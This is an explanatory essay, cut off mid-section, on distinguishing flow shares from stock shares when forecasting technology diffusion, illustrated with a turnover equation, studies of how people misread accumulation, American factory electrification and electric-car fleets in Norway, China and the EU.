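# Flow and stock measures in forecasts of AI diffusion and impact

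## Flow share, stock share and the rate that links them

Stock and flow measures are the two basic ways to count how far a technology has spread. A stock is the amount in use at a given moment, such as the cars on a country's roads or the people a firm employs. A flow is the amount added or removed over a period, such as the cars bought in a year or the staff hired in a month. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use both, often without saying which. AI's share of newly written code is a flow measure. Its share of all the code in use is a stock measure, and it can be several times smaller in the same month. A forecaster who mistakes the share of new code for the share of all code will expect AI's effects too early, while one who looks only at the share of all code may miss how fast things are changing.

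The flow share, written f, is the new technology's share of everything people add in a period. The stock share, written s, is its share of everything in use, also known as its share of the installed base. Suppose a town has 1,000 cars, 100 of them electric, and over a year its residents buy 80 cars, 40 of them electric, and scrap 60. The flow share of electric cars for that year is 50%, and their stock share at the start of the year is 10%.

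Additions can be gross or net. Gross additions are all 80 new cars, and net additions are the 20 left after subtracting the 60 that residents scrapped. Suppose 6 of the scrapped cars were electric. The electric fleet then grew by 34 and the petrol fleet shrank by 14, so electric cars account for 170% of the town's net growth. That figure is arithmetically correct but almost uninformative, so flow shares here always mean shares of gross additions.

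### Deriving the equation

K is the number of units in use, I is gross additions per year and D is retirements per year. N is the number of new-technology units in use, so s = N/K, and r is the new technology's share of retirements.

New-technology units increase with purchases and decrease with retirements:

dN/dt = fI − rD

The whole stock does the same:

dK/dt = I − D

Since N = sK, the product rule gives

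dN/dt = K·ds/dt + s·dK/dt

Substituting the first two lines into the last one gives K·ds/dt = fI − rD − s(I − D), and collecting terms gives

K·ds/dt = I(f − s) + D(s − r)

Here ds/dt is the speed at which the stock share changes. The I(f − s) term is the effect of buying: purchases raise the stock share whenever the mix of new units is richer in the new technology than the mix already in use. The D(s − r) term is the effect of scrapping. If old and new units retire at the same rate, then r = s, the scrapping term disappears, and what remains is

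ds/dt = (I/K)(f − s)

The turnover rate, I/K, is gross additions in a year divided by the existing stock. In the town it is 80/1,000, or 8%. The gap between the two shares is 40 percentage points, so the stock share should rise by about 3.2 points in the year. A direct count gives 134 electric cars out of 1,020, or 13.1%. The rise is slightly less than predicted because the gap narrows during the year.

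So the stock share always moves toward the flow share, at a speed that depends on the gap between them and the turnover rate. If the town's flow share fell from 50% to 30% next year, the stock share would still rise, because 30% is above its current 13%. The stock share falls only once the flow share drops below it.

Two special cases cover most of what a forecaster needs. If the flow share jumps from zero to a constant level f and stays there, the solution is

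s = f(1 − e^(−It/K))

If the flow share stays constant, the stock share closes half the gap between them in about 0.69 × K/I years. If the flow share rises linearly, the stock share eventually rises at the same rate, K/I years behind.

Units that entered the stock in the same period form a vintage, and each vintage has the flow share of its own period. The stock share is therefore an average of past flow shares, weighted by the number of surviving units in each vintage. When the flow share rises in a straight line, the stock share lags it by the average age of the units in use. With equal retirement and a steady turnover rate, that average age is K/I.

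Growth in the stock shortens the lag. If the stock grows at rate g and owners retire a fraction d of it each year, gross additions must cover both growth and retirements, so I/K = g + d. Even if owners retire nothing, a growing stock still turns over at rate g.

### Three turnover rates

The table applies both cases to three stocks that start with none of the new technology. In the middle columns, the flow share jumps to 50% and stays there. In the last column, it rises steadily from zero to 100% at the end of year ten.

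| Turnover rate (I/K) | Lag (K/I) | Stock share after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Steady climb: stock share when the flow share reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 2% | 11% | 20% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 years | 9% | 32% | 43% | 57% |
| 120% | 10 months | 35% | 50% | 50% | 92% |

Norway's cars are near the slow end of this range and AI chips are near the fast end. At a rate of 5% a year, a flow share of 50% leads to a stock share of about 2.5% after one year, so confusing the two gives an error of a factor of twenty. At 120%, confusing them causes little error after a year or two.

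The last column also shows that the lag can be shorter than K/I. In the 5% stock, the stock share is 21% when the flow share reaches 100%. The flow share passed 21% about eight years earlier, so the lag is about eight years, not the twenty that K/I gives. The full lag takes a few multiples of K/I to build up, and in a slow stock the flow share may reach its ceiling long before that. For slow stocks, it is safer to run the equation than to use K/I as the lag.

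The turnover rate can exceed 100% when a stock grows fast. Suppose a stock triples within a year, which is a continuous growth rate (g) of 110%, while owners retire 10% of it (d). The turnover rate, g + d, is then 120%. For every 100 units in place in January, owners add about 218 by December, which is 218% of the opening stock, 73% of the closing stock and 120% of the average stock over the year. The choice of denominator can change the answer threefold for a stock that grows this fast, but it hardly matters for cars, whose stock grows slowly.

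### Where the short equation fails

The short form, ds/dt = (I/K)(f − s), assumes that nobody upgrades units in place, that people use old and new units equally, and that old and new units retire at the same rate. Each assumption is doubtful for at least some kinds of AI.

An in-place upgrade, such as a software update, converts units already in use without replacing them. Suppose that owners of the table's stock with 5% turnover and a 50% flow share also update the remaining old units at a rate of 30% a year. The stock share after one year is then 27%, where the short equation gives 2%. Purchase figures would not include these conversions. If an update reaches every unit within a week, the turnover rate has almost no effect on the stock share.

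Whether people use old and new units equally matters because s counts units, while most economic effects depend on what people do with them. If owners use each new unit three times as much as each old one, a stock share of 10% is a 25% share of use. Where people stop using units, or keep them only as backups, long before scrapping them, the share of use is probably the better measure, though it is usually harder to get.

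The equal-retirement assumption fails early on because the new technology's units are young, and young units seldom break. As a result, r stays below s and the stock share rises faster than the short form predicts. Suppose the 5% stock does not grow, and nobody scraps a new-technology unit in the first ten years. A flow share of 50% then gives a stock share of 25% after ten years, compared with 20% in the table. The effect on the lag can be larger. If every unit lasts exactly twenty years, the average unit in use is ten years old, and the lag is ten years, whereas K/I gives twenty. People might also discard early versions of a fast-improving technology sooner than the older equipment beside them, which would push the error in the other direction.

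Lifespans also make the turnover rate vary over time. Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy (2025), in *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal*, assume that the number of units in use follows an S-shaped curve and that units have a spread of lifespans. Yearly production is then the sum of first purchases and replacements for worn-out units. When a technology spreads quickly relative to how long its units last, production surges, drops and then oscillates as each wave of units wears out. When it spreads slowly relative to lifespan, production climbs to a plateau and stays there. The paper matches the first pattern to nuclear power plants and the second to smartphones. A forecaster who measures I/K during a building boom and assumes it is permanent will therefore greatly overestimate how quickly the stock will turn over.

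Adoption of a technology is separate from intensity of use, which is how much an adopter uses it. Suppose 40% of firms use AI, all firms are the same size, and each adopter uses it for 5% of its work. AI is then involved in 2% of all work. The 40% is a valid stock share of firms, but reading it as a share of work overstates AI's involvement by a factor of twenty. A turnover equation cannot correct this error, because these firms have already adopted AI.

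### First purchases and the Bass model

The toy examples assume a flow share that jumps or climbs in a straight line. Actual adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off, and the standard description of that shape in marketing research is the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969. El Zarwi, Vij and Walker (2017), in *A Discrete Choice Framework for Modeling and Forecasting The Adoption and Diffusion*, use it as the benchmark for their own forecasts of a car-sharing service. It gives the probability that someone who has not yet bought the product buys it now:

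P = p + (q/M)·Y

M is the number of people who will ever buy, and Y is the number who have bought so far. The coefficient p is the chance of buying regardless of what others do, and q is the strength of imitation. In each period, a fraction P of the remaining M − Y people buy for the first time. First purchases peak somewhere in the middle, because there are few owners to imitate early on and few people left to buy later. The number of owners rises throughout.

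El Zarwi and colleagues draw the curves with p = 0.005, q = 0.3 and M = 100, values they picked only to show the shapes. First purchases peak in the fourteenth period at about 7.8 per period, when 49 of the 100 eventual buyers own the product. Around period 21, first purchases have fallen to 2.75, roughly a third of the peak. Someone who saw only the sales curve would describe a technology in steep decline, even though 90 people own it by then.

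In practice total sales fall less than this because owners buy replacements, which the Bass model leaves out and Le Bihan and colleagues include. Flat sales can therefore mean either that the technology has stopped reaching new people or that replacements have offset a decline in first purchases. Telling these apart requires knowing the number of owners.

### How people reason about accumulation

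Everything above follows from the rule that a stock rises when more goes in than comes out. A series of experiments suggests that many educated people have trouble applying it.

In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave students at MIT's business school a graph of water running into and out of a bathtub, or of cash moving into and out of a firm, and asked them to draw how the amount in the tub or account changed. Nearly all of them had taken calculus. In the easy version, the inflow switched between two constant levels, and 182 students met 77% of the marking criteria on average. In the harder version, the inflow rose and fell in straight lines, and 150 students met 48% on average. Only 47% of these students drew the stock rising whenever the inflow exceeded the outflow. Many students seemed to copy the shape of the flow onto the stock.

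The same paper takes an example from the modeller Jack Homer's work on drug policy. US survey data showed a sharp drop, beginning in the late 1980s, in the number of people who had ever used cocaine, and officials cited this as evidence that the war on drugs was working. People leave this stock only by dying, so it could not have fallen that fast even if nobody had tried the drug for the first time. Homer estimated that it had kept growing and probably passed 60 million by 1995, against an official figure of about 25 million.

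Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) looked for the cause in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* Their main tool was the department-store task, which shows a graph of how many people enter and leave a shop in each of 30 minutes. It asks two questions about the flows (when did the most people enter, and when did the most leave?) and two about the stock (when were the most people inside, and when the fewest?). None needs any calculation. More people enter than leave until minute 13 and fewer after that, so the shop is fullest at minute 13, where the lines cross. It is emptiest at the end, because the net loss after minute 13 is larger than the net gain before it.

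Of 173 graduate students, 96% and 95% answered the two flow questions correctly, compared with 44% and 31% for the two stock questions. When asked when the stock was largest, the students who got it wrong most often chose minute 8, when entries exceeded exits by the most. This was the answer of 29% of all the students. Cronin and colleagues call this error the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock should look like its flow.

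They then tried to eliminate the failure, but it persisted with a simpler graph, tables, plain text and a story about a bathtub. In one experiment, students got feedback and could leave early once all their answers were correct. On the first try, 16% got one stock question right and 13% the other, and some students still had wrong answers after six tries. In another experiment, 37 students were given a shop that started empty, with 10 people entering and 5 leaving every minute, and had to write down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net flow instead of the stock. In a third, 282 students had to draw the stock from a given pattern of flows. Only 54% drew the right shape, and 71% of the wrong drawings had the same shape as the inflow or the net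 flow.

The heuristic does work when the net flow grows exponentially, because the stock eventually grows at the same rate and the two curves look alike. This exception matters for AI because computing power and spending have grown roughly exponentially for years. The heuristic gives the right growth rate during the boom but fails once growth slows. It can't be used to infer shares, even during the boom.

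Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, dispute the claim that people fail to understand accumulation. They argue that the department-store task misleads people because the easy questions about peaks draw attention to the shape of the curves, the widest gap between the lines is a tempting answer, and a box marked "can't be determined" suggests that the problem may be insoluble. On the original questionnaire, students in Helsinki did about as badly as the Americans; 50% and 34% of them answered the two stock questions correctly. The researchers then removed the flow questions and the box, and first asked when the number of people in the store rose and when it fell. On one such version, 90% and 76% of students answered correctly. That class had no comparison group, but the researchers also tested a similar version with smoother curves against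 the original within one class, and 88% and 72% of the students given the new version answered correctly.

This is fair evidence against the stronger claim that people can't grasp accumulation at all. It is less reassuring about charts outside experiments, because asking when the number rose and when it fell gives the reader most of the answer, and a chart of AI's share of new code comes with no such prompt. The gains were also fragile. When the researchers split that opening question into two, one about rising and one about falling, the scores were only 58% and 48%. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* found the same failure among its 400 participants. In *How important is abstraction for understanding accumulation in environmental problem solving?*, a study of 353 students, a format that directed attention to the whole system helped, provided it stayed in place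 for the entire task.

Showing the same data as a stock or a flow can change people's judgments even when they don't confuse the two. In *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows*, Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio (2019) showed 100 people US private-sector employment from 2007 to 2013, either as the number of jobs or as the monthly change. During 2009 the economy was still losing jobs, but more slowly each month. Of those who saw the monthly changes, 66% said that Barack Obama had improved the economy in his first year, compared with 24% of those who saw the totals. In a follow-up, people saw only the data up to January 2009 and forecast a year ahead. Forecasts from the flow chart implied average losses of 918,000 jobs a month, compared with 296,000 from the stock chart.

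People judged the economy by the trend in the chart they saw, so flow charts did not always make it look better. For 2010, when monthly job gains were steady and total jobs were rising, 80% of those who saw the totals said the economy had improved, compared with 58% of those who saw the monthly changes.

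## Electric motors in American factories, 1899–1929

American factories switched from steam to electric power over roughly forty years, while the US census counted the horsepower of their engines and motors. Those counts let researchers follow a new technology's flow share and stock share from almost nothing to more than three-quarters of the total. Economists also use electrification as their example of a technology that spread for decades before productivity rose, so it is a common guide to the future effects of computers and now AI.

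### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change to electric motors largely from engineering journals and textbooks of the period. In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

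Factories probably first used electric motors in 1883. Early on, many owners replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. This arrangement, called electric line shaft drive, was close to an in-place upgrade because the machines ran on electric power but kept the same layout.

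In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting in perhaps 40 shops. With this arrangement, called group drive, managers could stop the shafts in one shop while the others worked, and could build shops in separate wings. A typical factory burned 20–25% less coal with group drive, but fuel was about 0.5–3% of the cost of a finished product, so the saving made little difference to total costs.

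Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space where belts had been, and extend a building without rehanging shafts. In 1901 Columbia professor F. B. Crocker summarized reports that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These figures probably overstate the typical gain because manufacturers had volunteered them at engineering meetings.

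Unit drive still took about thirty years to become the usual method. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and as late as 1928 a textbook described only a "trend" toward building motors into them. Cheap electricity from utilities also arrived late. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, and by 1919 most of it ran on purchased power. Few owners would write off working equipment early, so utilities found it easier to sell to firms building new plants. One Maine shoe factory kept its electric line shafts until 1962.

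Nobody collected full statistics on which drive systems factories used. Devine concludes from indirect evidence that unit drive became the most common only after the First World War. He cites F. H. Penney, a General Electric engineer, who wrote in 1926 that individual drives seemed to predominate "as far as newly installed equipment is concerned". Penney's remark covers only the flow of new equipment, so most of the machines then in use could still have been running from shafts.

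### Motors' share of horsepower

Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, give the census counts of factory horsepower. The last two columns below are calculated from them.

| Year | Motors (thousand hp) | All power equipment (thousand hp) | Motors' stock share | Motors' share of net additions since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 475 | 9,811 | 5% | |
| 1904 | 1,517 | 13,033 | 12% | 32% |
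| 1909 | 4,582 | 18,062 | 25% | 61% |
| 1914 | 8,392 | 21,565 | 39% | 109% |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 28,397 | 55% | 106% |
| 1925 | 25,092 | 34,359 | 73% | 159% |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 41,122 | 82% | 129% |

Taking the 61% for 1904–09 as motors' share of all factory power would have overstated that share by a factor of 2.4. Motors passed half of the total within ten years of 1909, though someone who saw only the 25% for that year might have expected steam to dominate for decades.

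These are shares of net additions, because the census counted equipment in place, not purchases. The 1909–14 share exceeds 100% because of how the census calculated total horsepower. It added prime movers (machines that turn fuel or falling water into mechanical power, such as steam engines and water wheels) to motors running on purchased electricity. The total leaves out motors running on a factory's own electricity, because it already includes the engines driving the generators. The motor column includes these motors, which grew by 1.8 million horsepower while prime movers grew by 1.5 million, so the column grew by more than the total. A net share also passes 100% when the old technology shrinks, as with the petrol cars in the town example, but prime movers grew in 1909–14.

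Devine's 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, avoids this mismatch by counting the equipment that drove the machines, which was all motors plus the prime movers that turned shafts directly. For 1929, this removes 10.0 million horsepower of engines that drove generators from the census total and adds 12.1 million horsepower of motors that ran on electricity generated in the factories. The total rises from 41.1 to 43.2 million horsepower, and motors' share falls from 82% to the 78% that Devine reports.

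By this measure, prime movers driving machines directly fell from 14.0 million horsepower in 1909 to 13.8 million in 1919 and 9.3 million in 1929. Motors accounted for 47% of net additions to horsepower in 1899–1909, 102% in 1909–19 and 132% in 1919–29. So the excess over 100% in the 1920s does reflect a decline in the old technology.

Motors' share of gross additions, which reflects what buyers were choosing, must have been lower than these net figures. Estimating it requires a retirement rate, which the census did not record. Direct drive shrank by 3.8% a year in the 1920s, so owners must have scrapped at least that much of it each year or switched it to driving generators. If they retired 4% of both kinds of equipment every year from 1899 on, motors made up about 35% of gross additions in the first decade, 73% in the second and 99% in the third. If they retired almost no motors, because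 motors were newer, the share in the second decade drops to about two-thirds.

Assuming 4% annual retirement, the gross flow share passed one half around 1908 and the stock share around 1918. In the census's net figures, the crossings fall in 1904–09 and 1914–19. Either way, the flow share reached one half ten years or a little more before the stock share. The 4% assumption also implies a turnover rate of 8–10% a year, for which the turnover equation gives a lag of ten to thirteen years.

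Electric motors' share of horsepower also overstates the share of machines they drove. If a factory left half its machines on an engine-driven shaft and gave the other half their own motors, with five times the capacity those machines had needed on the shaft, motors would make up 83% of its horsepower but drive only half its machines. Some of the rise in motors' share of horsepower in the 1920s probably reflects this extra capacity.

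### Output per man-hour

Devine compares these power figures with the economist John Kendrick's indexes of manufacturing productivity. Output per man-hour grew by 1.3% a year from 1889 to 1919 and by 3.1% a year from 1919 to 1953. Most of the acceleration came in the 1920s.

| Period | Motors' stock share, start to end (Devine's count) | Motors' share of gross additions (estimate) | Growth in output per man-hour, per year |
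|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 5% to 25% | 35% | 1.3% |
| 1909–1919 | 25% to 53% | 73% | 1.1% |
| 1919–1929 | 53% to 78% | 99% | 5.6% |

From 1929 to 1937 growth fell back to 2.0% a year. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, find much the same jump when they leave out the war years, which might otherwise make 1919 a misleading dividing line. They estimate that labor productivity grew by 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 and 5.1% a year in 1919–29.

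By 1919 motors supplied more than half of the power driving machines, but growth in output per man-hour had not yet picked up, so productivity lagged even the stock share. The economist Paul David offered an explanation in a short 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, and in a related working paper, *Computer and Dynamo*. He was responding to a puzzle about computers, which were spreading quickly through the American economy while productivity growth was low.

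As David and Wright recount the argument, it was unprofitable to replace plants that still worked, even those designed for water or steam power. Owners kept these buildings and often just added motors to the equipment inside. The large gains required single-story factories with no heavy shafting to support, where materials could move in a line from one machine to the next. Firms did not have the opportunity to build many of these until investment conditions improved in the 1920s.

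On this view, the stock that mattered was plants designed around unit drive, not the motor horsepower that the census counted, because a fully electric factory could still have the layout of a steam mill. The share of plants designed around unit drive started rising later than motors' share of horsepower.

Rough arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose every plant that switched to motors immediately produced 25% more per man-hour, the middle of Crocker's range. The 28-point rise in motors' stock share in 1909–19 would then add about 0.7% a year to average productivity growth, and the 25-point rise in 1919–29 would add about 0.6%. Motors spread at nearly the same pace in both decades, so a fixed gain per conversion cannot explain why growth rose from 1.1% to 5.6%. Either conversions in the 1920s brought much larger gains, or plants that had electrified earlier reorganized in that decade,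 or something other than electricity was raising productivity.

### Objections to using electrification as a template

*The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, in the newsletter Faster, Please, extends David's comparison to generative AI. David and Wright were more cautious about what the comparison could show. They note that computers and related machines provided less than 2% of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and 13.8% by 1990, which put computerization in the late 1980s roughly where factory electrification had stood around 1900. They thought this showed that disappointment with computers was premature, but not that a productivity surge had to come or that computers would follow the same path as motors, because the course of computerization depended on investment and policy decisions that nobody had yet made.

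David and Wright also answer critics who say that computers improve too quickly for the comparison to hold. They report that secondary motors, which they treat as a proxy for unit drive, spread in 1899–1914 at almost exactly the rate at which computers' share of equipment services later grew. This reply looks weak because Devine associates secondary motors with group drive. In his tables, they are the motors that ran on a factory's own electricity, and they averaged about 16 horsepower in 1909, compared with about 9 for motors on purchased power. If David and Wright mean the same motors, the matching growth rates are poor evidence about unit drive.

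A more serious difficulty is that electrification coincided with other changes in the 1920s. World War I, and then laws passed in 1921 and 1924, ended mass immigration from Europe. Relative to general prices, industrial wages were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that higher wages led firms to hire more selectively and keep workers longer, and that this change and electrification together produced the surge. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading. A forecaster who attributes the whole surge to motors will therefore expect too much from the next technology.

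David and Wright find evidence for electricity as a cause. Capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most, and this correlation strengthened during the 1920s. Productivity growth also accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, though higher wages would have reached every industry too. Britain provides a partial check on the wage explanation. Real unit labor costs in manufacturing rose about as fast there as in the United States between 1913 and 1924, around 4.5% a year. Yet total factor productivity (output relative to combined inputs, mainly capital and labor) grew by only 1.9% a year in British manufacturing in 1924–37, up from 0.6% before the war, compared with 5.3% in the United States in the 1920s. The check is only partial because British factories were also slower to get cheap power, as Britain built most of its national grid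 between 1929 and 1933.

The lag also varied between countries. Once British factories began to electrify, they did so faster than American ones had, and they had roughly caught up by the end of the 1930s. By 1930 Japan's transition was more complete than America's. Japanese productivity growth also accelerated less abruptly, from 2.2% a year in 1908–20 to 4.3% in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute both countries' speed to borrowing a technology that Americans had already worked out. Many of Japan's small workshops were also still unmechanized when electric motors arrived, so they had no steam plant to wear out. This fits David's view that old equipment slows adoption, but it also means that the lag depended on the adopting economy as well as the technology. A technology could spread much faster in an economy with less old equipment or with a leader to copy.

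Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) challenge the claim of delay more directly in *Powering Up Productivity*, which compares industries across American counties from 1890 to 1940. To isolate the effect of electricity, they combined each industry's energy use before electrification with each county's distance from an early hydroelectric plant. They found that electricity raised labor productivity rapidly and that the gains lasted, "in contrast with established narratives". Capital per worker and factory organization also changed quickly.

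Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, uses new plant-level data on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926. Plants that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to plants that did not. The data cover only one state, and better-run firms might have electrified first. Fiszbein and colleagues use a design meant to reduce the second problem.

Productivity can rise quickly in the plants that adopt motors while rising slowly in the national figures. If electrifying immediately raised a plant's output per man-hour by 25%, the 20-point rise in motors' share of the stock between 1899 and 1909 would have added only about 0.5% a year to the national average, which would be hard to notice in annual growth of 1.3%. Much of the apparent delay could then arise because a stock share ordinarily lags behind a flow share.

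The finding that organization changed quickly is harder to reconcile with David's account, which depends on old layouts surviving long after motors arrived. Both could be right if the plants that electrified early were disproportionately new and had no old layout to keep. That is plausible given how utilities found their customers, but it can't be tested with the census horsepower figures, which don't separate motors in redesigned plants from motors attached to old shafts.

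## Electric cars: share of sales and share of cars on the road

Government car registrations give both the flow and the stock every year. The American factory census counted motors in place but not purchases, so motors' share of gross additions had to be estimated. Norway has gone further with electric cars than any other country. Electrive's *Battery-electric cars dominate Norway* (2026) reports that 172,233 of the 179,550 new passenger cars registered there in 2025 (95.9%) ran on batteries alone. Statistics Norway's *Registered vehicles* lists 945,185 electric cars among the 2,944,403 private cars registered at the end of that year, or 32.1%, so the flow share was about three times the stock share.

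### Predicting Norway's stock share

According to Statistics Norway, the number of electric cars grew 19.8% in 2025, while the number of all private cars grew 1.9%. Working back from the year-end 2025 counts gives about 789,000 electric cars out of 2.89 million at the end of 2024, a stock share of 27.3%.

The turnover rate was 179,550 / 2.89 million, or 6.2%, and the gap between the two shares was 68.6 percentage points, so the short equation predicts a rise of about 4.3 points in the stock share. Counting the cars directly is slightly more accurate. The fleet grew by about 54,900, so about 124,600 cars must have left it. If electric cars left at the same rate as other cars, 27.3% of the cars that left were electric, and the stock share should have reached 31.5%. If no electric cars left, it should have reached 32.6%. The actual share was 32.1%, between the two estimates.

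Electric cars were 27% of the fleet, but the figures imply that they made up only about 13% of the cars that left it. This fits with electric cars being newer on average.

Used imports complicate this because they join the fleet without appearing in new-car sales. *Bruktbilrapport 2025* (2026), from the Norwegian Road Federation (OFV), counts 7,945 of them in 2025, of which 5,405 were electric. Including them moves the predicted range to 31.6–32.8%, which still contains the actual figure. It also raises the estimated number of electric cars that left the fleet to about 21,400, or 2.7% of those in use at the start of the year, compared with 5.3% of other cars. These rates are rough, because *Bilåret 2025*, by OFV's director Geir Inge Stokke (2026), gives 781,047 electric cars for the end of 2024, about 8,000 fewer than the Statistics Norway figures imply. On that count, only about 13,400 left.

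Used-car imports are small enough to ignore in a quick estimate for Norway, but not for Finland. Statistics Finland's *First registrations of motor vehicles 2025* reports 41,092 used imports and 71,890 new cars. Using new-car sales as gross additions in Finland would therefore miss more than a third of the cars added.

Scrappage figures are an equally poor guide to how many cars leave the fleet. Norwegians scrapped 79,073 private cars for a refund in 2025, about 60% of all the cars that left. They exported another 23,024, most commonly the Nissan Leaf, an early electric car, according to OFV's *Bilkvartalet 1.kvartal 2026 del 1* (2026). The rest probably had their number plates removed by their owners, since Statistics Norway counts only cars with plates.

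A one-year test is easy to pass because a stock share cannot change much in that time. The table below shows the short equation run over six years, starting from the actual stock share of 9.5% at the end of 2019. It uses Stokke's sales and fleet figures. His fleet totals are slightly smaller than Statistics Norway's, so the actual share for 2025 is 32.5% here. The turnover rate is sales divided by the fleet at the end of the year.

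| Year | New cars | Turnover rate | Flow share | Stock share, equation | Stock share, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 141,412 | 5.1% | 54.3% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| 2021 | 176,276 | 6.2% | 64.5% | 15.1% | 16.2% |
| 2022 | 174,330 | 6.1% | 79.3% | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| 2023 | 126,953 | 4.5% | 82.4% | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| 2024 | 128,691 | 4.5% | 88.9% | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| 2025 | 179,550 | 6.2% | 95.9% | 29.2% | 32.5% |

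The equation's final estimate is 3.3 points too low because it assumes that electric cars leave the fleet at the same rate as old diesels. Assuming instead that no electric car left the fleet in six years gives 33.7%, which is closer. Neither calculation includes used imports, which reached 21,233 in 2022 alone.

The turnover rate also jumped from 4.5% to 6.2% in 2025. Buyers rushed to buy before the VAT exemption for electric cars was cut on 1 January 2026, and they registered 35,188 cars in December alone. The equation's predicted rise for 2025 is 4.2 points at the actual turnover rate and 3.1 points at the 2024 rate.

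Norway's flow share, the electric share of car sales, had almost no room left to rise by 2026. It was 97.6% in the first half of the year, when the number of electric cars passed one million (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Elbilen er ikke lenger et storbyfenomen*, 2026), and 97.7% in November (*Gut 20.000 neue E-Autos*, 2026). Yet diesel cars still outnumbered electric ones in 7 of the country's 15 counties in October (Thronsen, *Dieselbiler fortsatt vanligst i nesten halvparten av fylkene*, 2026).

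### China's growing fleet

Plug-in cars made up 53% of new car sales in China in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in Pew Research Center's *In 2025, 97% of new cars sold in Norway were electric vehicles*. These figures include plug-in hybrids, which the Norwegian figures above leave out. Hannah Ritchie's *How quickly do electric car sales translate into cars on the road?* puts their share of cars on China's roads at 14%. Norway had similar shares in 2020, at 54% of sales and 12% of cars on the road.

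China's fleet should change faster from there because it is growing by about 6% a year, while Norway's grew by about 1% a year between 2019 and 2025. With 6% growth and a car life of 15 years, its turnover rate is about 10%, compared with 4.5–6.2% in Norway.

Ritchie projects electric cars' share of cars on the road, assuming that their share of sales rises by 5 percentage points a year and reaches 100% in 2035. If cars last 15 years on average, electric cars make up more than half of the fleet by 2032 and 90% in the early 2040s. If cars last 10 years, electric cars reach 90% several years earlier, in the late 2030s.

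The short equation gives a similar date for the halfway point, around 2033, but reaches 90% only in the late 2040s. The difference comes from which cars leave the fleet. The model in Ritchie's *How fast could your country's cars go electric?* tracks each year's sales as a vintage and retires cars by age. By the late 2030s the oldest cars are mostly petrol, so petrol cars disappear quickly. The short equation retires all cars at the same rate, which leaves a long tail of petrol cars that a real fleet would probably not have. The equation is good enough for a forecast of a few years, but forecasting when the old technology will be nearly gone requires tracking vintages.

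Sales shares usually rise more slowly near 100%, and China's fleet growth will fall below 6% once most households that want a car have one. Both would make the 90% date later than Ritchie projects.

### How long people keep their cars

Norwegians scrapped 5.5% of their private cars in 2013 and 2.7% in 2025. When cars last longer, electric cars' share of cars on the road rises more slowly. Emil Dimanchev, who led a study of electric cars and climate targets, told Axios in *One barrier to electric cars* that "there is too much focus on the flow, or vehicle sales". His study found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require both a ban on new fossil-fuel cars by around 2030 and an average life of under ten years for those already sold. The average life in the United States is 16 years.

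*Quantifying the impact of fleet turnover on electric vehicle uptake in Europe* (Möring-Martínez, Senzeybek and colleagues, 2025) estimates this impact for the EU and Norway. The model multiplies the number of cars registered in each past year by the probability that a car of that age is still in the country's fleet. The researchers estimated these probabilities, which form a survival curve, by comparing the number of cars of each age in 2021 with the number originally sold. Countries that import many used cars have more cars of some ages than original sales would account for, so the researchers added a second term to the curve for imports.

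In the nine EU countries with data back to 2008, the average lifespan of a car rose from 15 years in 2008 to 18.9 in 2021. The table gives the projected share of battery-electric cars across the EU and Norway under three assumptions about what happens next.

| Survival of cars | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age falls by about 20%, roughly to 2008 levels | 44% | 92% |
| 2021 survival rates continue | 36% | 85% |
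| Average age rises by about 20% | 31% | 78% |

All three assume that the EU allows only zero-emission new cars from 2035. The model reproduced the stock shares of 2014–2023 with an average error of about 0.1 percentage points. This is weak support for the 2050 figures, because electric cars were only 2% of the fleet in 2023.

Möring-Martínez and colleagues conclude that turnover matters more than the sales share. They project that electric cars will make up 28% of Czech cars in 2040. Norway's sales shares would raise this to 57%, and Luxembourg's turnover would raise it to 81%. The conclusion depends partly on using Luxembourg, where the average car is 6.2 years old, as the benchmark. Cars leave Luxembourg young largely because owners sell them abroad, and European countries could not all do that at once. The conclusion is safer after 2035, when electric cars would make up close to 100%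 of sales everywhere and turnover would be the main thing left to change.

### Paying people to scrap old cars

Governments have tried to speed up the replacement of cars by paying owners to scrap old ones. Naumov, Keith and Sterman (2022), in *Accelerating vehicle fleet turnover to achieve sustainable mobility goals*, modelled such programmes for the United States. They projected that without one, electric cars (including plug-in hybrids) would rise to 44% of sales by 2050 but only 27% of the fleet.

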